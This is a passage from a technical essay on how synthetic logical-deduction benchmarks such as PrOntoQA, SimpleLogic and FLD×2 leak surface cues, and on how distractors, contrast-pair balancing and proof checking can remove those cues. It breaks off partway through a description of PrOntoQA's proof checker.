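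Saparov and He don't report testing this rule. The printed answers are slight evidence that InstructGPT wasn't using it, because the rule gives the right label for both items, but the model got Alex wrong and two of the three answers shown for Polly are wrong. In both of those Polly answers, the model skipped the yumpus rule, continued up the chain and made up a rule, "Wumpuses are not angry" in one and "Rompuses are not angry" in the other. It may have taken "not angry" from the distractor. However, these examples were chosen to illustrate errors, and a model trained on thousands of items would have far more opportunity to learn the cue.

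The order of the sentences can also help because the position of the real rule isn't random, even though the generator inserts the distractor at random. In the top-down Alex item, the real rule is the fourth of the 16 sentences that describe the chain. If the generator chooses evenly among the 17 possible positions for the distractor, it comes before the real rule in four of them. Trusting the first sentence that mentions "hot" is therefore right in 13 cases out of 17, or 76%. For the Polly item, the same calculation gives 9 out of 17, or 53%.

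This cue tends to grow stronger with the hop count. Suppose a chain has *n* concepts, each taking up the same amount of text, and the generator picks evenly among the starting points that leave room for *h* hops ending in a property. A long proof has to end near the top of the chain. Counted from the top, the final concept is equally likely to be in any position from 1 to *n* − *h* + 1. The average share of the text that precedes its property sentence is (*n* − *h* + 1)/(2*n*), which is also the chance that the distractor comes first. In top-down order, trusting the first mention is therefore right with probability

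(*n* + *h* − 1) / (2*n*).

For a chain of ten concepts, this gives 50% accuracy at 1 hop, 60% at 3 hops and 70% at 5 hops. Trusting the last mention is equally accurate in bottom-up order. Because accuracy rises with the number of hops, the cue is especially harmful when comparing results across hop counts. The builder can easily remove it by shuffling all the rules after adding the distractor, and the repository has a random-order option.

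The query's polarity is a third cue, and the distractor can't affect it because it changes only the context. Answering by the query's polarity is still right with probability 1 − *p*, or 70% of the time if the generator negates 30% of its properties.

Saparov and He don't give PrOntoQA's value of *p*, and the README lists no option for setting it. Excluding distractors, 6 of the 16 properties in the Alex and Polly items are negative, a share that would make the query-only rule 62.5% accurate. But with only 16 properties, the 95% confidence interval for *p* runs from about 18% to 61%, so the generator may well negate half. About 1,200 items of this size would narrow the margin of error to one percentage point. The conclusions should also be counted separately, because they determine how well this cue works.

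In proofs that end at a concept, the query already reveals every label, and the distractor adds another cue. The distractor is always the negative sentence, as with the insects, so a model could ignore any sentence saying that something "is not a vertebrate" and rely on the other one. A benchmark builder can avoid both problems by using only proofs that end in properties.

The table compares the rules for a five-hop item in a top-down chain of ten concepts. It assumes that *p* is 0.3 and, for the counting rule, that the context has no other property sentences.

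| Surface rule | No distractor | Neutral distractor | Opposing distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| use a matching sentence, chosen at random | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| use the first matching sentence | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| count every "not" | 100% | 70% | 30% (70% reversed) |
| go by the query alone | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| use the matching sentence whose subject recurs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Research on ordinary question answering has already found a shortcut that still works despite new distractors. Each HotpotQA question comes with several Wikipedia paragraphs and is meant to require combining two of them. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a model that reads each paragraph separately and so cannot combine them. It still scored 67.08 on F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. When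 they replaced the distractor paragraphs with ones chosen to mislead the model, its score fell to 46.84. After they retrained it with the new kind of distractor, it scored 60.10.

Retraining recovered about two thirds of the lost performance, although the model still read one paragraph at a time. The new distractors made the cues it had learned unreliable, but it could still learn others. The same could happen with PrOntoQA if a model trained on items with opposing distractors learned the recurrence rule. A surface-rule audit should therefore include rules that a model could learn from the repaired items.

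### Giving the opposite answer its own branch

A quick way to make the distractor's subject recur is to add a second sentence about it, such as "Every yumpus is a lempus". But a model can still use a slightly better shortcut by checking whether any rule leads to the subject. "Each wumpus is a tumpus" leads to being a tumpus, but no rule leads to being a yumpus. To remove this difference too, the builder has to put the opposing sentence at the end of a *false branch*, a series of rules that leads to the opposite conclusion from a starting point that isn't Fae's.

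The branch can't join the chain just anywhere. If tumpuses were yumpuses, Fae would be both opaque and not opaque. If yumpuses were tumpuses, no yumpus could exist without contradiction. The branch can safely join above the last concept in the gold proof, because impuses have no rule about opacity. One way to do this is to make yumpuses another kind of impus:

> Each wumpus is a tumpus. Every tumpus is not opaque. Tumpuses are impuses. Each lempus is a yumpus. Every yumpus is opaque. Yumpuses are impuses. All impuses are shy. Fae is a wumpus. Sam is a lempus. True or false: Fae is not opaque.

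"Tumpus" and "yumpus" now appear three times each, and the answer is True. If Fae and Sam trade places in the two facts, the answer becomes False, although the query is unchanged and the context contains exactly the same words. No rule based on word counts can get both versions right, and neither can one that always answers from the first sentence about opacity. The builder should still shuffle the sentences, since the real rules might otherwise always come before the false ones.

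The false branch has to be as long as the real one. A solver can work backwards from the two sentences about opacity and discard whichever one leads to a dead end. With PrOntoQA's one-sentence distractor, this takes a single check, even in a five-hop item, because no rule or fact makes anything a yumpus. If the false branch has two links, the solver may have to go back two links. The gold proof still has five hops, but a solver that assumes the question has an answer can skip most of them. Hop counts are therefore most informative when the false branch starts from its own fact and has the same number of hops as the real one.

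Longer branches also lengthen the context. In a two-hop item, the branch above adds four sentences: two rules that match the gold proof, one link to the impuses and one fact. A five-hop item needs seven. To compare hop counts fairly, the builder can pad the shorter items with neutral sentences until all the contexts are equally long.

Rules with several conditions allow another kind of false branch. *BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of invented board games in which rules can contradict each other and a list of preferences states which rule takes priority. In one item, the frog builds a power plant if it has more money than the lion and the dog combined, which it does. A preferred rule forbids anyone who attacks the cat's fields from building one, but nothing shows that the frog does, so the first rule applies.

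The generator produces such cases by supporting all but one condition of the opposing rule. The solver then has to find the unsupported condition, so noticing that an opposing rule exists isn't enough. In the dataset's other type of conflict, the rule that gives the answer is also the preferred one, so the solver can ignore the opposing rule.

If 80% of conflicts are of the second type, a model can resolve 80% of them by always following the preferred rule, without checking whether the rule applies. If only 20% are, it can do equally well by always following the other rule. An even split would remove this shortcut. Kazemi and colleagues found that models trained on the task did better with either of the uneven mixtures than with an even split. They suggest that one type of conflict is easier to learn than two, which is compatible with models using the shortcut.

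### Distractors also make the task harder

Adding distractors may make a model less accurate even if it had been reasoning correctly, because it has more to read and more rules to choose from. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model had been using a shortcut.

In *RECKONING*, Chen, Weiss and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on ProofWriter questions of 2, 3 and 5 hops. The context held either only the facts and rules needed for the question, or those plus distractors, an average of seven unneeded facts and rules per question. The distractors lowered label accuracy by 23.2 points when training scored only the answer, and by 28.6 points, to 70.9%, when training also required the model to write out the relevant facts and rules. A model that never saw the context scored about 64%, so the distractors removed most of the benefit of reading it.

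With the second training method, the model reproduced the relevant facts and rules exactly about 99% of the time without distractors, but only 49.4% of the time with them. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from failing to select the right sentences. However, the experiment provides little evidence about how much harm one distractor does in PrOntoQA, because it used seven distractors and a model with 124 million parameters, and it didn't separate neutral sentences from opposing ones.

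In BoardgameQA, Kazemi and colleagues added zero, one or two distracting facts at each step of two-hop problems. A few distractors did little harm to the models they had trained on the task, perhaps because the extra facts kept the models from learning accidental patterns. More distractors lowered these models' accuracy substantially. PaLM 540B, which was prompted with worked examples instead of being trained on the task, lost a little accuracy with each increase. When a model trains on the data, a single distractor may therefore make each problem harder but also make the training more useful, which partly offsets the added difficulty.

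In *Lost in the Noise* (January 2026), Lee, Jo and colleagues tested whether distractors still affect models that write a long chain of thought. They ran seven reasoning models on 11 sets of questions and tasks, none of which is a synthetic deduction test. They presented each question alone, with irrelevant material such as a random document, or with a text that another model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

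| Model | No distractor | Random document | Similar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 50.2 |

These scores are harmonic means, which give extra weight to a model's worst results, but Gemini's ordinary average also falls, from 80.2 without distractors to 57.0 with similar text. The effect varied between tasks. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Gemini scored 87.7 without distractors, 81.3 with a random document and 83.2 with similar text. DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.0, 69.8 and 41.4 under the same three conditions.

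Lee and colleagues also grouped the distractors by how closely their meaning matched the question. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning. Longer distractors did not lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers attribute the confusion to similarity rather than length. This is good evidence about what makes models write more, but they don't report how accuracy changed with distractor length alone.

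This matters for PrOntoQA because an opposing distractor resembles the query more than a neutral one. "Every yumpus is opaque" repeats the word "opaque" from the query. It could therefore lower accuracy by removing the lookup cue or by drawing the model's attention, and a comparison with no distractor can't separate these effects from the effect of adding a sentence. Saparov and He's remark that InstructGPT predicted labels almost perfectly without distractors is based on such a comparison.

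Worked examples in the prompt can also affect the result. Saparov and colleagues removed the distractors from the worked examples but kept them in the test items. Most results barely changed, but GPT-3.5 did worse on modus ponens. In the Sally item, it copied many irrelevant sentences into its proof, probably because every sentence in the worked examples had been useful. These examples also listed their sentences in a fixed order, while the test items were shuffled, so the missing distractors may not explain the whole drop. Testers should keep the worked examples the same when comparing different kinds of distractor.

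### Comparing neutral and opposing distractors

The best way to separate the loss of the cue from the added difficulty is to test neutral and opposing distractors in the same contexts. The tester puts both at the same position and matches their length, subject and polarity, so that both versions of a context have the same number of "not"s. For example, "Every yumpus is loud" can be the neutral match for "Every yumpus is opaque", and "Every yumpus is not loud" the match for "Every yumpus is not opaque".

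A third kind of distractor helps measure the effect of similarity. An *agreeing distractor* attaches the queried property to the irrelevant concept with the same polarity as the real rule, as in "Every yumpus is not opaque". It resembles the query as much as an opposing distractor does, but lookup still works because both matching sentences give the same answer. The two kinds differ by one word in any single item, but they have the same average length over a set in which half of the rules are negative.

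Suppose a tester runs 400 five-hop contexts in each version, uses the same worked examples throughout, and gets these invented results:

| Version | Sentence added to the wumpus item | Does lookup work? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no distractor | none | yes | 95% |
| neutral | Every yumpus is loud. | yes | 93% |
| agreeing | Every yumpus is not opaque. | yes | 92% |
| opposing | Every yumpus is opaque. | no | 67% |

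Adding an irrelevant sentence lowers the score by 2 points, and repeating the queried property lowers it by 1 more. Reversing the polarity lowers it by another 25. Most of the drop therefore depends on which answer the irrelevant sentence supports, and very little comes from general difficulty or similarity.

The tester can estimate how often the model used lookup with the mixture formula. If deduction is right 67% of the time in both the neutral and the opposing version, the estimated share of neutral items that the model answered by lookup is

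*s* = (0.93 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) = 0.79.

This estimate is probably a little too high, because the opposing sentence may also interfere with deduction. If deduction would have been right 72% of the time with a neutral sentence, *s* falls to (0.93 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72) = 0.75. That hardly changes the conclusion, but it would if the neutral version had scored 75%, because the same 5 points of interference would then account for more than half of the gap between the two versions.

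Using the same contexts also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the model answers 112 contexts correctly only with the neutral sentence and 8 only with the opposing one. The difference is 104 out of 400, or 26 points, with a margin of error of about 4.7 points. Contexts where both answers were right or both were wrong don't contribute to the difference. A tester should therefore report the two counts as well as the averages, separately for each hop count.

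Distractors can't distinguish lookup from a different error, in which a model correctly works out that Fae is a tumpus but then reads the yumpus sentence by mistake. An agreeing distractor would hide both errors, and an opposing one would expose both. Deleting a middle link of the proof and allowing "Unknown" as an answer can help tell them apart.

Equal scores with neutral and opposing distractors would not rule out a shortcut either, because the recurrence rule works in both versions. To check for that rule, a tester can replace the opposing sentence with a full false branch. If accuracy falls, the model may have been relying on recurrence, or the longer context and extra rules may have made the problem harder. A neutral branch with the same number of rules, ending in "Every yumpus is loud", would show how much of the fall comes from the added material alone.

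## Balancing the data when a model is trained on it

A model has a much better chance of finding a cue through training than from a prompt. PrOntoQA's prompts contained eight worked examples. A surface rule that is right 60% of the time fits about five of the eight, but random guessing would fit at least five 36% of the time, so the examples give almost no evidence that the rule works. Over 100,000 training items, the same rule is right about 60,000 times, which is 63 standard deviations above chance. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, so even a weak cue can influence what the model learns.

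Removing one cue is not enough, because a trained model can learn to use another. Zhang and colleagues made this argument in 2022 with SimpleLogic, the test in which a model decides whether a statement about Alice is provable. They concluded that such cues are inherent in the task and nobody can remove them all. Later work suggests that benchmark builders can remove many of them more easily than Zhang and colleagues implied.

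### One task, two ways to sample it

A small SimpleLogic item looks like this:

> If kind, then rich. If rich, then tall. If rich, then shy. If calm, then proud. Alice is kind. Query: Alice is tall.

The label is True because "kind" implies "rich" and "rich" implies "tall". Real items use 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, with up to four rules per adjective, and need 0 to 6 reasoning steps. Every sentence follows a fixed template.

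Zhang and colleagues began by proving that their model, BERT, has the capacity for the task. They set its weights by hand so that each layer performs one round of *forward chaining*, which means applying every rule whose conditions already hold and adding the conclusions to the known facts. This hand-built network solved every problem of up to 10 steps, so if a trained BERT fails on such problems, the failure must come from what it learned.

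They then needed training data. Picking evenly among all possible items doesn't work, because more than 99.99% of them have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The paper therefore uses two other methods:

- *Rule-priority* sampling picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills in the facts and rules at random, picks a query, and works out the label by forward chaining.
- *Label-priority* sampling starts by marking each adjective true or false and arranging the adjectives in layers. It then writes one rule for each adjective above the first layer, with conditions from the layer below, and adds random rules that can link any layers but never contradict the labels.

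Either method can produce any SimpleLogic item, but the two differ in how often they produce particular items. For each method, the researchers generated 80,000 items at each depth from 0 to 6, trained BERT on most of them, and tested it on items from both methods. The table gives accuracy in percent by depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
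| rule-priority | rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| rule-priority | label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| label-priority | rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| label-priority | label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

Each model is nearly perfect on the kind of data it was trained on and far worse on the other. The third row is the strangest because accuracy rises from 53.0% at depth 2 to 69.2% at depth 6. Deduction should not get more reliable as proofs get longer, so something else about the deeper items must be helping the model.

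Training on both kinds of data didn't solve the problem. The model was again nearly perfect on new items of both kinds. But on a slightly altered label-priority set with more alternative proofs, its accuracy fell from 98.1% at depth 0 to 55.2% at depth 6.

This is strong evidence that BERT had not learned a general procedure for deduction, since the templates, vocabulary and logic were the same throughout. But it doesn't show that the model was using a surface cue, because BERT might have learned a rough version of deduction that fails on unfamiliar arrangements of rules. To show that a cue was involved, the researchers had to identify one and remove it.

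### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a context can make an unprovable statement provable, but it can never make a provable statement unprovable. If a program picks rules at random, more statements will therefore tend to be provable in contexts with more rules. In the rule-priority data, 49.9% of the items with 38 rules are True, compared with 92.7% of the items with 80 rules.

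The same reasoning applies to facts and to the conditions in a rule. A rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one. Zhang and colleagues measured the average number of conditions per sentence, counting each fact as one condition, and found that the share of True items falls as this average rises.

To remove the rule-count cue, they discarded items until half of those with each number of rules were True. Simply throwing out the surplus would have left 6,822 items with 38 rules but only 339 with 80. They wanted to keep the original spread of rule counts, so they had to generate extra items. If the rarer label makes up a share *m* of the items with some feature, filling half of the places with that label takes

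*k* = 1/(2*m*)

times as many items as before. At 80 rules, *m* is 0.073 and *k* is about 6.8. Balancing items with up to 110 rules would have taken more than 100 times the original data, so the researchers stopped at 80 rules, which covers 90% of the items. Even that meant generating 5.6 million items to keep 560,000.

The results at depth 6 show what the work achieved.

| Tested on | Trained on original data | Trained on balanced data |
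|---|---|---|
| original rule-priority items | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| balanced rule-priority items | 88.3% | 94.4% |
| label-priority items | 57.3% | 68.1% |

The model trained on the original data loses 7.2 points when the rule count stops being informative. The paper attributes the whole loss to this cue, but the model trained on balanced data also loses 2.6 points, so the balanced items are probably a little harder. The remaining 4.6 points are a better estimate of the cue's contribution. Removing the cue also raised accuracy on label-priority items by almost 11 points, though it remained far below 97%.

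Removing several cues together takes much more data. Among items with 15 facts, 90.8% are True, and balancing them takes about 5.5 times the data. If the average number of conditions is also between 2.65 and 2.75, 97.5% are True and balancing takes 20 times the data. Among those that also have exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are True and balancing takes 55.6 times the data. Other combinations may require even more, and some predictive features may be too complicated for anyone to think of.

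The argument that these cues are inherent is convincing for randomly generated contexts, but it doesn't apply to every deduction test. In PrOntoQA, a coin flip decides whether the query is the conclusion or its negation, so the number of rules in the context can't predict the label. The estimate of how much work balancing takes also assumes that the builder generates items at random and discards most of them, and editing items into matched pairs would take a different amount of work.

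### How deep is a statement that nobody can prove?

Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, worked with SimpleLogic's generators and found a cue in how the earlier researchers had balanced depth.

For a provable statement, the shortest proof has the same depth whether a solver works forwards from the facts or backwards from the query. An unprovable statement has no proof to measure, so its depth depends on how the solver searches. Consider this item:

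> If loud, then rich. If rich, then tall. Alice is kind. Query: Alice is tall.

A solver working backwards finds that "tall" needs "rich" and "rich" needs "loud", then gets stuck at a depth of 2. A solver working forwards from "kind" can't apply any rule, so the forward depth is 0.

The 2022 datasets used backward depth for unprovable statements, which put items like this one in the same group as provable items of depth 2, where forward chaining always runs for at least two rounds. In random contexts, most of the unprovable items balanced this way have a shallow forward depth. A model could apply the rules for a round or two, check whether anything new keeps appearing, and guess from that. This shortcut uses a little real deduction, but much less than the nominal depth suggests.

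Vompa and Tammet instead use forward chaining to measure the depth of both provable and unprovable statements. A provable statement's depth is the round in which it first appears, and an unprovable statement's depth is the last round that produces anything new. Their training set has 50,000 items of each label at every depth from 0 to 6. Building it means discarding many shallow items, because the number of random items falls exponentially as proofs get deeper. The number still fell when they fixed every problem at 30 adjectives, 30 rules and 3 facts.

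Under the new definition, forward chaining still tends to run for more rounds on provable items than on unprovable ones. In a provable item of depth 2, it may continue to round 4 after finding the query, while in an unprovable item of depth 2 it always stops at round 2. Before any further editing, a training item that runs past round 6 is always provable. A builder could remove this difference by balancing the total number of rounds as well.

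### Building contrast pairs with r2

Vompa and Tammet's r2 method edits each training item into a near copy with the opposite label. The model then trains on both items, which form a contrast pair.

To make a provable rule-priority item unprovable, the program removes the rule or fact whose removal leaves forward chaining as deep as possible. It usually adds a replacement to hide the change. After removing a rule, it has an 80% chance of adding another with the same conclusion but with conditions that don't complete the proof. After removing a fact, it has a 90% chance of adding a different fact. It repeats these steps until the query is unprovable, and gives up after 100 attempts.

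In the first example about Alice, the program could replace "If rich, then tall" with "If proud, then tall". Now "tall" depends on "proud" and "proud" depends on "calm", which no fact or rule supports. The item still has one fact and four rules, "tall" still appears twice, and forward chaining still runs for two rounds because "rich" leads to "shy".

Making an unprovable item provable is simpler. The program adds one rule that completes a proof of the right depth, then removes an existing rule with the same conclusion. In the example, this would exactly reverse the edit.

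Label-priority items need slightly different treatment. Removing and replacing one rule was enough for 80.3% of the provable ones. For another 19.5%, the program changed the query to an adjective that the context doesn't prove.

The next table shows how strongly several features correlate with the label in the rule-priority data. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation to the label, and 1 or −1 means that the feature determines the label. The last column converts the correlations into the accuracy of guessing the label from a cutoff on that feature, before and after r2. This conversion assumes that the feature follows a bell curve with the same spread for both labels. A correlation of *r* then gives an accuracy of Φ(|*r*|/√(1 − *r*²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

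| Feature | Original items | Edited items | Both together | Guessing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| times the query's adjective appears | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 | 68% → 53% |
| rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 | 71% → 55% |
| number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 | 61% → 51% |
| rules per fact | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 56% → 54% |
| average number of conditions | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 | 53% → 51% |

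Most of the correlations change sign in the edited items because the edit reverses the label but keeps the feature roughly the same. A perfect edit would produce exactly the opposite correlation, so the correlation in the combined data would be zero. These edits are imperfect, especially for the number of rules per fact, where most of the original correlation remains. On label-priority data, r2 worked better and left no correlation above 0.034 in absolute value among the paper's ten features.

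The combined rule-priority data still fail the single-feature test. A correlation of 0.131 would cross the strict cutoff for 500 features after about 1,000 items, and the model trains on 1.4 million items in each pass through the data. But a rule that is right 55% of the time is a poor substitute for deduction, so the remaining cues may matter much less than the original ones.

A more serious problem is that the correlations cancel only when original and edited items are mixed. Vompa and Tammet point out that a model might learn to tell the two kinds apart and then use the cue in opposite directions for each. If the cue is the number of times the query appears, this strategy would be right about 68% of the time on the originals and 62% on the edits, or 65% overall. A builder can check for this by training a classifier to separate original items from edited ones. If the classifier does no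 better than chance, a model is less likely to get around the balancing this way.

### What the balancing achieved

Vompa and Tammet trained small eight-layer models from scratch on rule-priority data and tested them on both kinds. In the results below, the models give only the label. Besides r2, the researchers tried three other changes, in every combination:

- A *corrective objective* trains the model to give the label directly and also to write out a derivation, with neither answer visible to the other.
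- A *bidirectional mask* lets each part of the question take account of what comes later as well as what came before.
- *Feed-forward blocks* add more computation at each position.

The table shows the average effect of each change, in percentage points, for problems with up to 30 adjectives and a depth of up to 6.

| Change | Label-priority test | Rule-priority test |
|---|---|---|
| corrective objective | +18.9 | +19.6 |
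| bidirectional mask | +8.4 | +7.7 |
| r2, with the corrective objective | +7.1 | −0.5 |
| r2, without the corrective objective | −0.6 | −27.5 |
| feed-forward blocks | −2.4 | −4.3 |

The effect of r2 depends heavily on the corrective objective. A model with none of the four changes scored 87.9% on rule-priority items and 56.8% on label-priority items. Adding r2 alone cut the first score to 55.7% and left the second almost unchanged at 58.2%. The rule-priority test still contained the original cues, but the model trained with r2 hadn't learned to use them, and it hadn't learned much deduction either. The researchers suggest that such a model has nothing easy to learn from once the shortcuts are gone.

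This result makes it likely that much of the 87.9% came from cues. It could also mean that r2 made the task so hard that the model barely began to learn, and both explanations may be partly right. Balanced data may need to be combined with a training method that helps the model learn the deduction.

With both the corrective objective and the bidirectional mask, adding r2 left accuracy on rule-priority items at 98.4% and raised it on label-priority items from 81.0% to 85.7%. A test from the same generator would not have shown this improvement.

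Because r2 doubles the data, the researchers also ran a comparison in which both models were trained on the same number of items. Over three runs, average label-priority accuracy rose from 76.9% to 85.1%. The standard deviation of the gain across runs was 6.4 points, so its size is uncertain. At depths of 7 to 12, accuracy rose more consistently, from 54.5% to 61.9%, but remained poor.

The balanced model also shows internal signs of deduction. Its answers took more layers to settle when the proof was deeper, which shouldn't be necessary for reading a surface cue. When every rule had one condition, the number of layers was close to the logarithm of the depth, as it would be if the model were joining short chains into longer ones. When every rule had three conditions, the number was closer to the depth itself. In models with up to 128 layers, direct answers caught up with written reasoning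 on label-priority items of up to depth 6, though written reasoning remained better on deeper ones.

Prompted models are a useful comparison because they haven't been trained on data from either generator. Vompa and Tammet gave several open models with about 30 billion parameters one worked example each. When these models had to answer directly, their accuracy on label-priority items was close to 50% from depth 2 onwards. With a chain of thought, Qwen 3 scored above 90% on both kinds of data. In the 2022 experiment, the much smaller BERT scored at least 99% on label-priority items at every depth after training, without a chain of thought. A trained model's high score can therefore reflect its training data more than its general ability to reason.

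### Controls in a 2026 generator

Another way to deal with the rule count is to put several possible conclusions in the same context. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a generator called ScaleLogic. Each question gives one set of facts and rules and usually four candidate statements, exactly one of which is provable. A model can't use the total number of rules to tell which one, because the candidates all share the same context.

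The generator builds a separate proof for each candidate, working backwards from the conclusion and using new predicates at each step so that no other proof exists. It leaves one proof intact and breaks each of the other three by damaging one *axiom* (a starting fact or a rule). The wrong candidates therefore have nearly complete proofs of the same depth as the right candidate's.

The program randomizes parts of each question to try to keep the wording from revealing the answer. It draws new names and predicates for every question, and the predicates are meaningless five-letter strings, so a model can't learn that a certain word usually appears in the right answer. The program also shuffles the facts and the candidates.

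The program damages an axiom chosen uniformly at random from the whole proof. If it always damaged the last rule, a model could check only that rule for each candidate.

In settings with negation, each statement has a 50% chance of being negated wherever it appears, so "not" is no more common in a broken proof than in an intact one. The program then breaks a proof by either removing an axiom or adding or removing "not" in one of its statements.

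These are good controls, but Wang and colleagues report no scores for surface rules, and the design suggests at least one that should work slightly better than chance. In the simplest setting, a proof of depth *D* has *D* rules and one starting fact, and the program breaks it by removing one of these *D* + 1 axioms. If it removes the last rule, the candidate's predicate usually disappears from the context. A model could cross out any candidate whose predicate is missing and guess among the rest. With *q* = 1/(*D* + 1), its accuracy would be

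(1 − *q*⁴) / (4(1 − *q*)).

That is 46.9% at depth 1 and 28.1% at depth 8, compared with 25% for random guessing. Distractors lower these figures a little if they mention the missing predicate. Because this cue gets weaker with depth, it would exaggerate the drop in accuracy from short to long proofs.

In a setting with negation but no "or", a model can also detect reversed polarities by matching words. Every mention of a statement in an intact proof has the same polarity there, so a reversed statement has the opposite polarity from its other mentions. The model would still have to work out which candidate the mismatch affects.

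The same paper shows why poor results on other tasks aren't always evidence of a shortcut. Training the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on correct written proofs raised its accuracy on new ScaleLogic questions from 34.4% to 97.3%, but its average score on eight other benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science, fell from 49.4% to 24.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the model specialising and forgetting general skills, which is plausible because it had learned from complete proofs. Forgetting is much less likely to explain BERT's failure on SimpleLogic, where both test sets used the same sentences and the same logic.

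### Variety in FLD×2

The corpus FLD×2 takes a different approach, which relies on variety more than on matching the two labels. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, built it to improve language models' reasoning in general, and they set out four principles for such data:

- Include facts that the model can't already know. FLD×2 fills its statements from a vocabulary of about 100,000 words, compared with at most 100 in RuleTaker.
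- Include cases where the premises aren't sufficient. The corpus has up to 20 distractors per item, many of them close copies of real premises with something missing.
- Use many rules of inference and many proof lengths. FLD×2 has about 50 rules and proofs of one to eight steps.
- Express each logical form in many ways. The corpus has dozens of wordings for each.

The distractors matter most to a builder worried about shortcuts. If the proof uses "If Alice is kind, then Alice is tall", the generator may add "If Alice is kind and rich, then Alice is tall" without establishing that she is rich. A model that relies on familiar words will treat both rules as usable. To avoid this mistake, it has to check every condition.

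Morishita and colleagues tested each principle by training the 8-billion-parameter model LLaMA-3.1 on versions of the corpus that lacked it.

| Training data | Average over 31 benchmarks | Logic benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| no extra training | 47.9 | 42.8 |
| full FLD×2 | 52.0 | 52.2 |
| small vocabulary | 51.4 | 52.2 |
| no distractors | 50.6 | 49.9 |
| only two rules of inference | 50.7 | 50.4 |
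| only one-step proofs | 51.1 | 51.5 |
| one wording per form | 51.3 | 52.2 |

Removing the distractors did the most harm, although all the differences are small. The experiment compares these distractors with none, so it doesn't show that they work better than random ones. A model trained on an earlier version of the corpus, with random distractors, fewer rules and a smaller vocabulary, scored almost the same, at 51.9 overall and 51.6 on logic.

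The larger 70-billion-parameter model improved from 49.6% to 81.6% on RobustLR, the benchmark built from contrast questions. This gain is encouraging because the questions come from a different generator, and a model that ignores small changes in a rule scores worse on them.

Even so, the audit of mandatory steps showed that variety in FLD×2 does not guarantee that a proof needs its stated number of steps. The researchers also left the synthetic training corpora out of their evaluation because models trained on such data often overfit to its superficial cues.

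### Can balancing ever be enough?

The strongest argument that the data can be balanced is that a contrast pair balances every feature the edit leaves unchanged, including features nobody has listed. A builder who filters random items has to identify each cue and then spend computing time on each combination of cues, whereas editing takes only one edit per item. Producing all the r2 edits for 15 passes through the training data took about 12 hours on 20 processor cores, while balancing the rule count alone took Zhang and colleagues 20 hours on 40 cores. The programs differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that the long computing times in the 2022 paper come largely from filtering.

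However, a model can learn from whatever an edit changes. In r2, for example, the program sometimes removes a rule without adding another. A more careful edit would leave a subtler trace. No builder can remove every feature that predicts the label, because the correct deduction also predicts it. The other features matter in practice only if an easier method can use them to come close to the same accuracy. The r2 results suggest that a builder can make the known easy methods very weak, but they can't rule out a partial deduction that works on most items.

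Balancing the training data can push a model towards deduction, especially when the training method also helps it learn the steps. But the model could still score well on the same data without deduction, so the builder also needs a test set in which the cues are related to the answers differently.

Testing a model on data from a second generator doesn't necessarily expose a shortcut. The query's adjective appears more often in True items in the rule-priority data (a correlation of 0.431) but slightly less often in the label-priority data (−0.068), so a model that relies on this cue will do badly when it is trained on one and tested on the other. The number of rules correlates positively with True in both (0.277 and 0.416), so a model that counts rules could still appear to generalise.

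The edited half of an r2 dataset is a better test for this. For a model trained only on the original items, nearly all of the measured cues will point the wrong way in the edited ones. One of these cues is the number of rules, whose correlation is −0.247 in the rule-priority data and −0.410 in the label-priority data. A model that deduces should score about the same on both halves at each depth, while a model that counts rules should do worse on the edited half.

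## Scoring the proof as well as the answer

Besides changing the questions with distractors or balanced data, a tester can stop giving full credit for a bare True or False. A guess gets the label right half the time, but a model that hasn't followed the rules will rarely write out five correct hops. Saparov and He designed PrOntoQA for this kind of marking. They report label accuracy and *proof accuracy*, the share of written proofs that validly connect the premises to the conclusion. *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends mechanical checks like theirs over judging whether a proof looks plausible.

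### How the checker works

PrOntoQA's checker runs the generator's grammar in reverse to translate the context, the gold proof and each sentence of the model's chain of thought into formulas. For example, "Fae is a cat" becomes cat(fae), and "cats are carnivores" becomes ∀x(cat(x) → carnivore(x)).

The checker then takes the model's sentences in order and tests whether each one follows from the context and the sentences it has already accepted. For "Fae is a carnivore", it finds a rule with that conclusion and tests whether Fae meets the rule's condition, which may require another rule. It classifies each step in three ways:

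- *Validity.* A step is strictly valid if it restates a context sentence or follows by modus ponens. It is broadly valid if it also needs a way of combining rules, such as deriving "cats are mammals" from "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are mammals". Otherwise it is invalid.
- *Atomicity.* A step is atomic if it takes exactly one application of an inference rule. Going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal" is valid but not atomic.
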